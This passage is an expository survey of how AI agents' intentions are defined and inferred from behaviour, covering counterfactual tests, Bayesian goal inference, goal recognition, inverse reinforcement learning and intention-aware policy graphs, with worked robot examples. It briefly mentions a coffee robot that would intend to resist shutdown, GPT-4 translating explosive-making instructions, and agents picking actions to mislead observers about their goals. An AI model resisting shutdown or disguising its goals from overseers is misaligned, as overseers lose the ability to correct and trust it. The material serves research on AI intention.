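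When the bonus is 7, going left is worth 15.3. Guaranteeing the parcel raises the value of going right to only 14.4, and guaranteeing the bonus raises it to only 11.7. The robot goes right only if both are guaranteed, so it intends both. The bonus is now a separate reason to go left because it is worth more than plugging in at the charger.

The final version of the definition also considers the circumstances in which an outcome occurs. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which also gives a high reward, though the algorithm's recommendations can't cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition picks out the best outcome the agent considers possible, so if sleep gives the highest reward, the definition implies that the algorithm intends only for the user to fall asleep.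 Ward and colleagues' definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular circumstances, and requires the set of those circumstances to be minimal too. Under this definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch when its recommendation affects whether they do, and intends nothing when the user is asleep.

Their full condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂:

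expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π in the circumstances W

where Y and W contain nothing superfluous. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome according to the agent's own model of the world. The outcome must also affect the agent's utility. Tire wear that costs the robot nothing can never be intended, while the sensor bonus of 1 affects utility and still fails the test, so affecting utility is necessary but not sufficient.

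The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if somebody else had taken care of it. If the robot has to resist being switched off in order to bring the coffee, it also intends to resist.

### What the observer has to decide

The result of the test depends on which alternatives the observer considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay. He values the pay at 5 and the work itself at −1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which he values at 3, and the other would please his parents, which he values at 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. If we compare this job with the other one, he intended only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. If we compare it with not working, he also intended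 to earn the money.

The same thing happens with the robot's bonus of 1. Suppose the only alternative to going left is waiting forever, which is worth 0. Guaranteeing the parcel raises the value of waiting to 9, which is still less than the 9.9 for going left. Waiting is worth as much as going left only if both the parcel and the bonus are guaranteed, so the robot now intends both. The bonus is a side effect only if going right is also one of the alternatives. Treating it as a side effect seems better when the robot really could have gone right, but the definition leaves the choice of alternatives to the observer.

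Ties are also a problem. If a second path to the parcel is as good as the first, no outcome has to be guaranteed to make it so, and the minimal set is empty. Taken literally, the definition then implies that the robot doesn't intend to deliver the parcel. To get the obvious answer, that it does, the observer has to leave the second path out of the comparison.

The observer also has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends only the collision, but if we treat them as one outcome, the person also intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it is appropriate to treat them as one when the person can't imagine hitting the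 man without killing him.

Splitting the reward of 10 into 5 for the delivery and 5 for clearing the corridor doesn't change the robot's action values at the fork, but it does change what the robot intends. Without the sensor bonus, guaranteeing either outcome now raises the value of right to 0.9 × (6 + 5) = 9.9, so the robot intends both. Applying the test therefore requires knowing how much each outcome contributes to an action's value, which can't be determined from the value alone.

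### Testing for intention from behavior

An observer often doesn't know an agent's beliefs or what it values. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioral version of their definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the environment is changed to make an outcome certain. The minimal-set requirement still applies. They prove that the behavioral version agrees with the original if the agent responds optimally to every such change and gives up its old policy whenever an alternative is equally good. They also acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can have intentions under this version, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

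Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did.

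These conclusions are plausible, but the experiment only approximates the test. The test requires that the agent get the coin whatever it does, whereas putting the coin in front of the agent only makes it easy to get. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every minimal set would be infeasible. They write that, strictly, the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

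Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple.

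In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made it clear what the instructions were for, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Alternatively, it may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, so the change in behavior is weak evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

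Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the test into a multiple-choice benchmark. A typical question asks what to advise a user with a headache, and in a second version the user has already taken a painkiller. A model scores if it picks a helpful answer to the first version and a different helpful answer to the second. Larger models did better, and several of the strongest at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, came close to a perfect score.

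In another set of questions, the models could choose an unethical way to reach a goal, such as spreading rumors about a superior so that the user could get the superior's job. None of the models consistently chose the unethical option when the goal required it and a neutral option when it didn't.

Ward, Yang and colleagues say that multiple-choice questions give a narrow view of intention, and that evaluating GPT-4 on questions it had written was circular. A model could also do well on the helpful questions just by not recommending what the user had already done.

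### Agents without a model of the world

Q-learning is *model-free*, which means that the agent learns what its actions are worth without learning what they lead to. A robot trained this way may have a table with 9.9 next to "left" and nothing about a parcel. It is hard to see how this robot could intend to deliver a parcel on Bratman's account, which ties intention to plans. Ward and colleagues' original definition raises the same difficulty because it relies on the agent's own model of cause and effect.

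Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can have intentions. They compare its decision-making to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Once trained, the agent recognizes a situation and looks up what to do, much as people do when they act from habit. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional even if the person doesn't deliberate over them.

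This comparison has two weaknesses. On Schlosser's account, as Ashton and Franklin report it, a person acting from habit must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, and nothing in the robot's training corresponds to that. They also warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems, and that the division gives no scientific support to claims about algorithms.

Ashton and Franklin's legal argument is more direct. An agent that gets a reward for X could be said to desire X. If training made an action more likely because the action tended to bring about X, the agent could be said to act on a belief that the action might bring about X. This would meet all of Duff's conditions. But they wonder whether this stretches the idea of belief too far, since an agent without a model doesn't know whether X is possible from where it is.

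To get around this, they suggest looking for something like disappointment in agents that estimate values, in the spirit of Duff's test of failure. The temporal-difference error, an obvious candidate, doesn't separate intended outcomes from side effects. The robot values its situation at the drop-off point at 11. If the delivery fails, the error is 1 − 11 = −10, and if the bonus fails to arrive, it is 10 − 11 = −1. Both are disappointments, though the robot intended only the delivery.

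Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only together with the environment it trained in. The guarantee test supports this. Suppose someone else will deliver the parcel today whatever the robot does, and the robot will still get the reward. If nothing in its state description reflects this, its table stays the same and it goes left, so by the behavioral test it didn't intend the delivery. If it retrains under this arrangement, the value of right rises to 14.4 and it learns to go right. Since the training process responds to the guarantee but the trained robot doesn't, it seems more accurate to say that training produced the left turn because of the parcel than that the robot turns left in order to deliver it.

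*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This may help in deciding who is responsible, but it can misidentify what the agent itself intends. The goal of CoinRun is to collect the coin, but one agent trained on it ignored the coin when it was not in its usual place.

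Still, an agent doesn't have to plan to pass the test. Suppose the robot's state description includes whether someone else is delivering the parcel, and the robot has trained both with and without that help. Its table then has separate entries for the two situations, and it goes right as soon as it detects that help is coming. By the behavioral test, it intends the delivery when it goes left, even though it only looks up a number.

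A table like this covers only the changes that the robot met in training. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which adapts almost optimally to a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. "Model-free" describes how an agent learns, so a network trained this way could still contain such a model, or even plan with it. The case against intention is strongest for an agent like the robot with the simple table, which keeps turning left even when the parcel no longer gives it a reason to.

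## From a value gap to a goal: the inference and its premises

An observer can rarely rerun events with the parcel's delivery guaranteed. More often they see the robot turn left once and want to work back from the turn to the goal behind it. Action values allow this if five premises hold:

1. The action values are the agent's own.
2. The agent chooses its actions because of those values.
3. It chooses by softmax, so a larger value gap makes for a more reliable choice.
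4. The observer knows β, which sets how strongly value gaps steer the choice, and β stays constant.
5. The agent's true goal is among the candidates that the observer compares.

An action is then evidence for the goals that would give it a higher value than its alternatives, and the observer can calculate how strong the evidence is.

A "goal" here is a reward function, such as one that gives 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 for anything else. If the function rewards only one outcome, an intention can easily be inferred from the goal, because a robot that turns left only to deliver the parcel passes Ward and colleagues' test for intending the delivery.

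### The calculation

Under softmax choice, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. If we divide the probability of one action by that of another, the sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The left side is the log-odds of a against b, and the right side is β times the value gap.

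This formula compares two actions under one goal, but the observer has seen one action and wants to compare several goals. Bayes' rule does this:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g)

P(g) is how probable the observer thought goal g was beforehand, and P(a | s, g) is how probable the action would be if g were the goal. To find the second number, the observer needs a separate set of action values for each candidate goal. Only the gaps matter, since the softmax formula can also be written as

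P(a | s, g) = 1 / Σ exp(−β [Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, b)])

where Q_g stands for the action values of an agent with goal g.

Suppose the observer considers two goals for the robot. One rewards only the parcel and the other only the charger, with the same rewards of 10 and 6 as before. The action values at the fork are:

| Goal | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel only | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Charger only | 0 | 4.86 | 5.4 |

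At β = 1, a robot whose only goal is the parcel turns left with probability 0.71, and one whose only goal is the charger does so with probability 0.0028. A left turn therefore favors the parcel by about 250 to 1. An observer who first thought the two goals equally likely should now be 99.6% sure of the parcel. If the observer had instead thought the charger 1,000 times as likely, knowing that the battery was almost flat, the charger would still be about four times as likely after the turn.

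The evidence is much weaker when β is low:

| β | Robot turns left | Robot waits | Robot turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Parcel, 1.9 to 1 | Parcel, 1.05 to 1 | Charger, 2.3 to 1 |
| 1 | Parcel, 250 to 1 | Charger, 1.3 to 1 | Charger, 7,200 to 1 |

Waiting is weak evidence of the robot's goal because it leaves the robot free to pursue either one on the next step. For each goal, the value of waiting is a tenth below that of the best available action, a gap of 0.9 for the parcel and 0.54 for the charger. At β = 1, waiting slightly favors the charger because a robot pursuing the smaller reward loses less by waiting. If the rewards were equal, waiting would be no evidence for either goal. But with these unequal rewards, ten waits in a row at β = 1 favor the charger by about 11 to 1, even though the robot hasn't moved.

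### What the size of a gap shows

The calculation depends heavily on the premise that the agent chooses by softmax. A greedy agent takes the best action whether the gap is 0.001 or 10, so its behavior doesn't show how large the gap is. If the robot is greedy, a left turn rules out the charger as the goal. Waiting has probability zero under both goals, so if the robot waits, Bayes' rule gives no answer and the observer can only conclude that one of the premises is false.

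A robot that chooses greedily but picks at random a tenth of the time turns left with probability 0.93 if it wants the parcel and 0.03 if it wants the charger. A left turn is therefore 28 times as likely if it wants the parcel, regardless of the size of the gaps between its action values. This means the gap does not measure the strength of the agent's motive. Even in a softmax agent, the gap determines only how reliably the agent chooses one action over another.

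β is also hard to separate from the values. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves a softmax agent's behavior unchanged, so β means nothing until the observer has fixed the units of reward. Uncertainty about β weakens the evidence more than one might expect. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. The left turn now favors the parcel by only about 5 to 1, far closer to the 1.9 for a noisy robot than to the 250 for a reliable one. A reliable robot heading for the charger would almost never turn left, but a noisy one would do so 23% of the time, and the observer can't rule out the noisy one.

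### The missing candidate

Neither of the two goals the observer considers is correct, because the robot gets a reward for the parcel and a smaller one for the charger. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidate goals even when none is correct, so the observer can become 99.6% sure of a goal the robot doesn't have.

Adding the true reward function as a third candidate helps less than one would hope. A robot with both rewards turns left with probability 0.70 at β = 1, against 0.71 for a robot that wants only the parcel. If all three goals were equally likely at the start, the left turn leaves "parcel only" at 50.4%, "both" at 49.4% and "charger only" at 0.2%. The observer has learned that the robot is more interested in what lies to the left, but not whether it cares about the charger. To find that out, they would have to watch it somewhere without a parcel. (Some goals can't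 be told apart even then, because different reward functions can produce the same values.)

### How people infer goals

People often make inferences like this. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. They built a model for each explanation. All three models use softmax choice and Bayes' rule, but the first assumes one fixed goal, the second allows the goal to change, and the third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. They compared these models with a simple heuristic, which takes the goal to be whatever the agent has most recently moved toward.

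In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and a wall. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some clips the wall had a gap, but the dot went around the end of the wall. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. The gap was a shortcut to B, so if the goal is B, going around the wall has a lower action value than going through it.

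In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four example paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. The models' predictions had these average correlations with people's judgments:

| Model | During the path | In hindsight | Predicting a new path |
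|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, and Baker and colleagues found that most of the difference came from a small number of clips. The case for inverse planning is stronger in the third experiment, where the heuristic did poorly because it couldn't represent a stop on the way.

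The premises depend on one another, as the best-fitting values of β show. In the first experiment, β was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the model whose goal could change. A model that allows only one fixed goal has to treat any detour as noise, so an observer who considers too few kinds of goal will think the agent more careless than it is. An observer can also make the opposite mistake, because adding enough subgoals will explain any path perfectly. Baker and colleagues limit this by giving more complex goals a lower prior probability, so their model attributes a single small detour to noise but repeated detours through the same place to a subgoal.

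These correlations measure how well the models match people's judgments, which may not be correct. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens and, in the first experiment, that each was moving toward a goal, so participants didn't have to work out whether the dots had goals.

### Recognizing goals with learned action values

Engineers use the same inference for a task called *goal recognition*. The system receives a list of candidate goals and a partial record of what an agent did, and has to pick the one the agent was pursuing. For example, a kitchen robot that can tell what someone is cooking can fetch the right utensils without asking.

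Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, use the costs of plans instead of action values. For each candidate goal, they run a planning program twice to find the cost of reaching the goal in a way that fits the observations and in a way that doesn't. The difference between the two costs plays the same role as a value gap and determines how probable the goal is. Suppose the robot could reach the parcel in two steps through the left corridor or in six steps by another route. Seeing it enter the left corridor would then be evidence that it wants the parcel, because that route is four steps shorter.

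A planner needs a description of how the world works, and running it repeatedly while the agent is moving takes time. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, do most of the computation in advance. They use Q-learning to build a separate table of action values for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They then compare incoming observations with each table and choose the goal whose table fits best.

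The choice rule they call softmax divides each action value by the sum of the action values in that state, after shifting the values if any are negative. It doesn't exponentiate them, as true softmax does. At the fork, waiting has a probability of 47% under both goals, so it isn't evidence for either. The left turn has a probability of 53% if the goal is the parcel and exactly zero if the goal is the charger. The rule has no β, and adding the same amount to every action value changes the probabilities, which doesn't happen with true softmax. The log-odds formula therefore doesn't apply to this method.

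Amado and colleagues tried three measures of fit. The first adds up the action values of the observed actions. The second uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the observed actions with the probabilities from their rule. The third is the first step at which the agent took an action with a probability of 0.1 or less under that rule.

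The sum of action values is biased toward goals with larger rewards. At the fork, waiting scores 8.1 for the parcel and 4.86 for the charger, so it counts as evidence for the parcel. Giving every goal a reward of 100 removes this bias, but a nearby goal still scores higher than a distant one.

The researchers tested their methods on 210 problems in three settings: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and moving around a grid. Each problem had four candidate goals, which they deliberately chose to be easy to confuse. In some problems the recognizer saw only 10% of the steps. In the noisy problems, the agent took two wrong steps and needed two more to recover. The average accuracies were:

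| Setting | Sum of values | Divergence | First unlikely step | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Blocks, noisy | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Hanoi, noisy | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Grid | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Grid, noisy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Here "planner" means Ramírez and Geffner's method. The noisy rows leave out the problems with the fewest observations, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows.

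The accuracies are higher than the share of problems in which a recognizer picked the right goal, because it also gets credit for rejecting wrong goals. With four candidates, naming one at random would score 0.625 on average. With only 10% of the steps observed in the grid, the divergence measure's accuracy of 0.90 meant that it picked the right goal in eight problems out of ten. The planner often returned several tied goals, which lowered its accuracy even when the true goal was among them. Amado and colleagues claim that their method performs better in noisy environments. The table supports this for the blocks and the Hanoi puzzle, but the planner did best in the noisy grid.

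In these experiments, a planning program with no Q-table produced the observed behavior, so the action values were not the agent's own. The recognizer's tables weren't accurate either, because Amado and colleagues stopped training after 500 episodes whether or not the values had settled. The method still worked because the tables only had to rank four goals, and the true goal was always one of them. A recognizer can therefore pick the right goal without its action values matching anything inside the agent, so its success isn't evidence that the agent has those values.

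Later systems learn in other ways but keep the list of candidate goals. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) uses actor-critic learning. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a policy that takes the goal as an input, so it doesn't need to train a separate policy for every goal. *GRAIL* (2026) learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations.

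*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) extends the problem to groups, where the observer must infer both who is on each team and what each team's goal is. If four agents can form any teams and each team has three possible goals, there are already 309 hypotheses to compare. The method scores each hypothesis with a policy it learns, and explicitly does not assume access to the agents' true policies.

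### Working back from choices to values

The log-odds formula can also be used to calculate a value gap from an agent's choices. If the robot goes left 37 times for every time it goes right, and β is 1, the value gap is the logarithm of 37, or about 3.6. An observer who knows how often an agent chooses each action can recover all the gaps this way and then look for rewards that would produce them. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior.

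In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to mice whose goals may change. They assume that a mouse has a few reward functions, which they call intentions. At each moment, the mouse makes a softmax choice under one intention, and it switches between intentions with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which intention each stretch of behavior belongs to and estimating the rewards for each intention.

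They first tested the algorithm on a simulated agent whose intentions they knew. The agent set out across a five-by-five grid and sometimes gave up and went home, usually after running into a barrier. At each step, the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the agent had given up matched the truth. This was a favorable test because the simulated agent switched abruptly between two goals, as the algorithm assumes.

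The data on real mice came from earlier experiments. In one, two groups of ten mice, one of them short of water, spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations and a single source of water. After a penalty for extra complexity, a model with two intentions described each group best. It also predicted held-out paths better than a model in which goals change gradually. In the thirsty group, one intention led straight to the water and the other back to the entrance. In the other group, one intention kept the mouse wandering and the other again led to the entrance.

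Zhu and colleagues call the intention that leads to the entrance "tired". The inferred rewards show only that the mouse was heading for the entrance. Tiredness is a reasonable guess about why it went there.

In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly most of the time, the researchers switched which spout gave water. Models with two and three intentions fitted about equally well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they found the result easier to interpret biologically. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the intention labeled "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration".

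"Disengaged" mice tended to stay with a spout that had just given water, but after a mistake they chose about equally between the two spouts. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a separate intention with its own rewards. But a mouse that wanted water as much as ever and chose carelessly after mistakes would behave much the same. Their method can't represent this because it fixes β at 1, so any drop in consistency has to appear as a change in what the mouse wants.

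### Separating preferences from irrationality

The disengaged mouse is an instance of a general problem. What an agent does depends both on what it wants and on how well it turns its wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part the *planner*, which is any rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

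If the robot always turns left at the fork, for example, all of these explanations fit:

| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To deliver the parcel | It takes the best action |
| To avoid delivering the parcel | It takes the worst action |
| Nothing | It turns left regardless |
| To turn left, for its own sake | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the robot in more places may not reveal whether it values deliveries. A robot that disvalues deliveries and always chooses the action it values least behaves exactly like one that values deliveries and always chooses the action it values most. Even guaranteeing the delivery would affect both in the same way. In the softmax formula, this corresponds to reversing the signs of β and all the value gaps, which leaves the log-odds unchanged. So an observer who claims to know β has already assumed that it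 is positive, meaning that the agent tends to choose what it values more.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not reliably identify what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given combination of planner and reward function. Any such program has to contain enough information to generate the agent's behavior. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does contains little else, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards adds only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person also has to specify their biases in detail, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture makes it more complex than the absurd explanations. Their results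 also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inferring preferences. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose building a small set of them into the algorithms that infer preferences. Softmax choice with a positive β is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong for humans because human errors are often systematic.

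The theorem is about observers who see only behavior. Someone who can inspect the robot and find a table of action values, along with code that picks the highest one, doesn't have to guess the planner. That is why the values must be the agent's own and must drive its choices. Either condition can fail, especially in agents that use their values only during training, but an observer can check both by examining the agent.

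Without such access, an observer may use the wrong choice model and not notice. Suppose the robot wants only the charger, but a faulty sensor makes it turn left at this fork every time. An observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 treats each left turn as new evidence that the robot wants the parcel. After three runs, they favor the parcel by more than 15 million to 1, and further runs make them more confident.

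Assuming the wrong value of β does less lasting harm here. If the robot wants the charger and its β is really 0.1, it turns left 23% of the time, and an observer who assumes β = 1 counts each left turn as evidence of 250 to 1 for the wrong goal. But the robot also turns right 40% of the time, and the observer counts each right turn as evidence of 7,200 to 1 for the charger, so with enough observations they will reach the correct answer. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study the general problem of wrong choice models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

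These errors are accidental, but an agent that knows someone is inferring its goal can also choose actions that suggest the wrong goal.

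## Measuring intention by the chance of reaching a goal

Inferring a goal from an agent's choices requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. An observer who can watch the agent for a long time can instead count how often it goes on to reach a supposed goal. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, use such counts to calculate what they call the agent's intention. Their method requires no access to the agent's code, rewards or values, so it also applies to agents that have no action values.

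### Building a policy graph

The method starts by simplifying the agent's states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues worked with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it to a service counter. Only delivery earns points. The researchers' simplest description of a state covers what the cook is holding, how far along each pot is, and which move would take the cook toward each kind of item.

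The observer then estimates P(a | s) from how often the agent took each action in each simplified state, and P(s′ | a, s) from how often each action led to each next state. These frequencies form a *policy graph*, with the simplified states as nodes and the observed moves as links. Each graph came from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

If the description leaves out something the agent responds to, the graph will misrepresent the agent. To check for this, the researchers had a substitute player choose actions at the frequencies given in the graph, and compared its score with the original agent's. In one kitchen, the original averaged 108 points and a substitute based on the simplest description scored nothing. Adding what the other cook was holding didn't help, but adding where the other cook stood brought the substitute's score up to the original's.

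### From a supposed desire to an explanation

Next, the observer proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of states and an action to take in one of them. The desire to serve soup, for example, covers every state in which the cook holds soup and faces the service counter, and the action is to put the soup there. The agent's *intention* in state s, written I_d(s), is the probability that it will eventually fulfill desire d starting from s.

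Take a robot that often goes for the parcel but not always. At the fork it turns left 60% of the time, waits 20% of the time and turns right 20% of the time. The supposed desire is to be at the drop-off point and deliver. The robot always delivers once it gets there, so its intention at the drop-off point is 1. The calculation works backward from there. Turning left at once contributes 0.6 to the robot's intention at the fork. Waiting once and then turning left contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, waiting twice contributes 0.024, and so on. The contributions add up to 0.75. (The algorithm drops contributions below a cutoff, usually 1 in 10,000.)

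A small probability of reaching a goal is a poor reason to say that an agent intends it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore have the observer choose a *commitment threshold*, C, and ignore any intention whose probability is below it. With C = 0.5, the robot at the fork intends to deliver the parcel. To see the effect of the threshold, the observer measures how much of the time the agent has an intention above it and how often the agent goes on to fulfill such an intention. Lowering the threshold lets the observer explain more of the agent's behavior, but more of the explanations turn out to be wrong.

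To explain why an agent took an action, the researchers calculate how much the action raises the intention on average:

expected intention increase = Σ P(s′ | a, s) I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

For the robot's left turn, the increase is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the observer can say that the robot turned left to further the delivery. The increase is −0.75 for turning right and 0 for waiting. If the agent has no intention above the threshold in that state, the researchers treat the action as unintentional.

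An action can also be a gamble, as when people buy lottery tickets to get money even though they will probably end up with less. When an action doesn't raise the intention on average, the observer can therefore report the probability that the action will raise it, and the average intention in the cases where it does. But the formula for this probability also counts cases in which the intention stays the same. It gives a probability of 1 for waiting at the fork, although waiting gets the robot no closer to the parcel.

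### Results in Overcooked

The researchers tested a pair of agents that learned to play together by reinforcement learning. They also tested an agent that imitates human players, paired with a partner trained to work with it. As a baseline, they used an agent that acts at random.

With a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from a kitchen where the cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter down the middle. One of the agents trained together had an intention above the threshold 77% of the time, and fulfilled 91% of these intentions. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, one cook in each trained pair mostly filled the pot and the other mostly served. The observer could explain the servers' behavior only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

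Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, point out that training never rewarded the cooks for putting onions in a pot. Their intention to do so was still high, because serving soup requires it. So the method can detect intermediate goals that the reward function doesn't include.

Gaps in the explanations were also informative. In one game, a cook had no recognizable intention for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that its partner had failed to pass it a plate.

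But high intention figures don't show that the graph captures the agent's behavior. The random agent also appeared to fulfill its intentions reliably, though it had no purpose. It appeared to have intentions less than 0.1% of the time, in states where random moves soon lead to one of the supposed desires. In the kitchen where the simplest description produced a substitute that scored nothing, the two intention figures were about the same as with the better descriptions.

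The explanation for an action can rest on a very small increase in an intention. In one example from the 2024 paper, a cook stands at a pot of finished soup with a dish in hand, and its intention to serve is 0.82. The explanation for scooping up the soup is that this has "a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01" in that intention. The increase is oddly small, since the cook can't serve the soup without scooping it up.

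The 2025 paper has a similar example, from a graph that also records where the other cook is and what it is holding. The other cook stood near the dishes and might have been about to take one. In this situation the agent often left the serving to the other cook, so its intention to serve was only 0.505. Scooping up the soup raised that intention by 0.08, eight times as much as in the first example, even though the agent was less likely to serve than it was there.

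### Real driving data

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 city driving scenes from the nuScenes collection, each about 20 seconds long. Humans drove the cars, but this makes no difference to the method because it only counts what happened. The researchers described each moment by eleven features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was in front of it. They proposed both safe desires, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

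At a threshold of 0.5, the car had at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and it fulfilled these intentions 92.0% of the time. These figures are high partly because one of the desires is easy to fulfill. A car "keeps its lane" if it goes straight, accelerates or brakes while pointing along the lane, which covers most ordinary driving. The car had the intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0% of the time, and fulfilled it in 83.6% of those cases.

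The definitions of the desires can also make the results misleading. The car intended to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time and did so in 90.2% of those cases. But it counted as ignoring a sign if it was moving near one without braking for just one moment. The data contain two frames per second, so a driver who brakes half a second later still counts as having ignored the sign. At night, the car never intended to obey or ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs, or that the labels or the car's vision may be at fault.

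They also examined one scene closely. The car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in front of it, and it brakes. For this moment, the only intention they report above the threshold is a lane change to the right, at 0.589. They then calculated explanations for braking and for an action the car didn't take:

| Action | Supposed purpose | Intention increase |
|---|---|---|
| Brake (taken) | Change lanes to the left | 0.008 |
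| Accelerate and turn right (not taken) | Change lanes to the right | 0.411 |

The obvious reason for braking is to avoid a crash, but the list of desires didn't include avoiding crashes. Montese and colleagues give this omission as the likely explanation and plan to add desires such as avoiding obstacles. Inference with Bayes' rule has the same problem, because an observer can only choose among the goals on the list.

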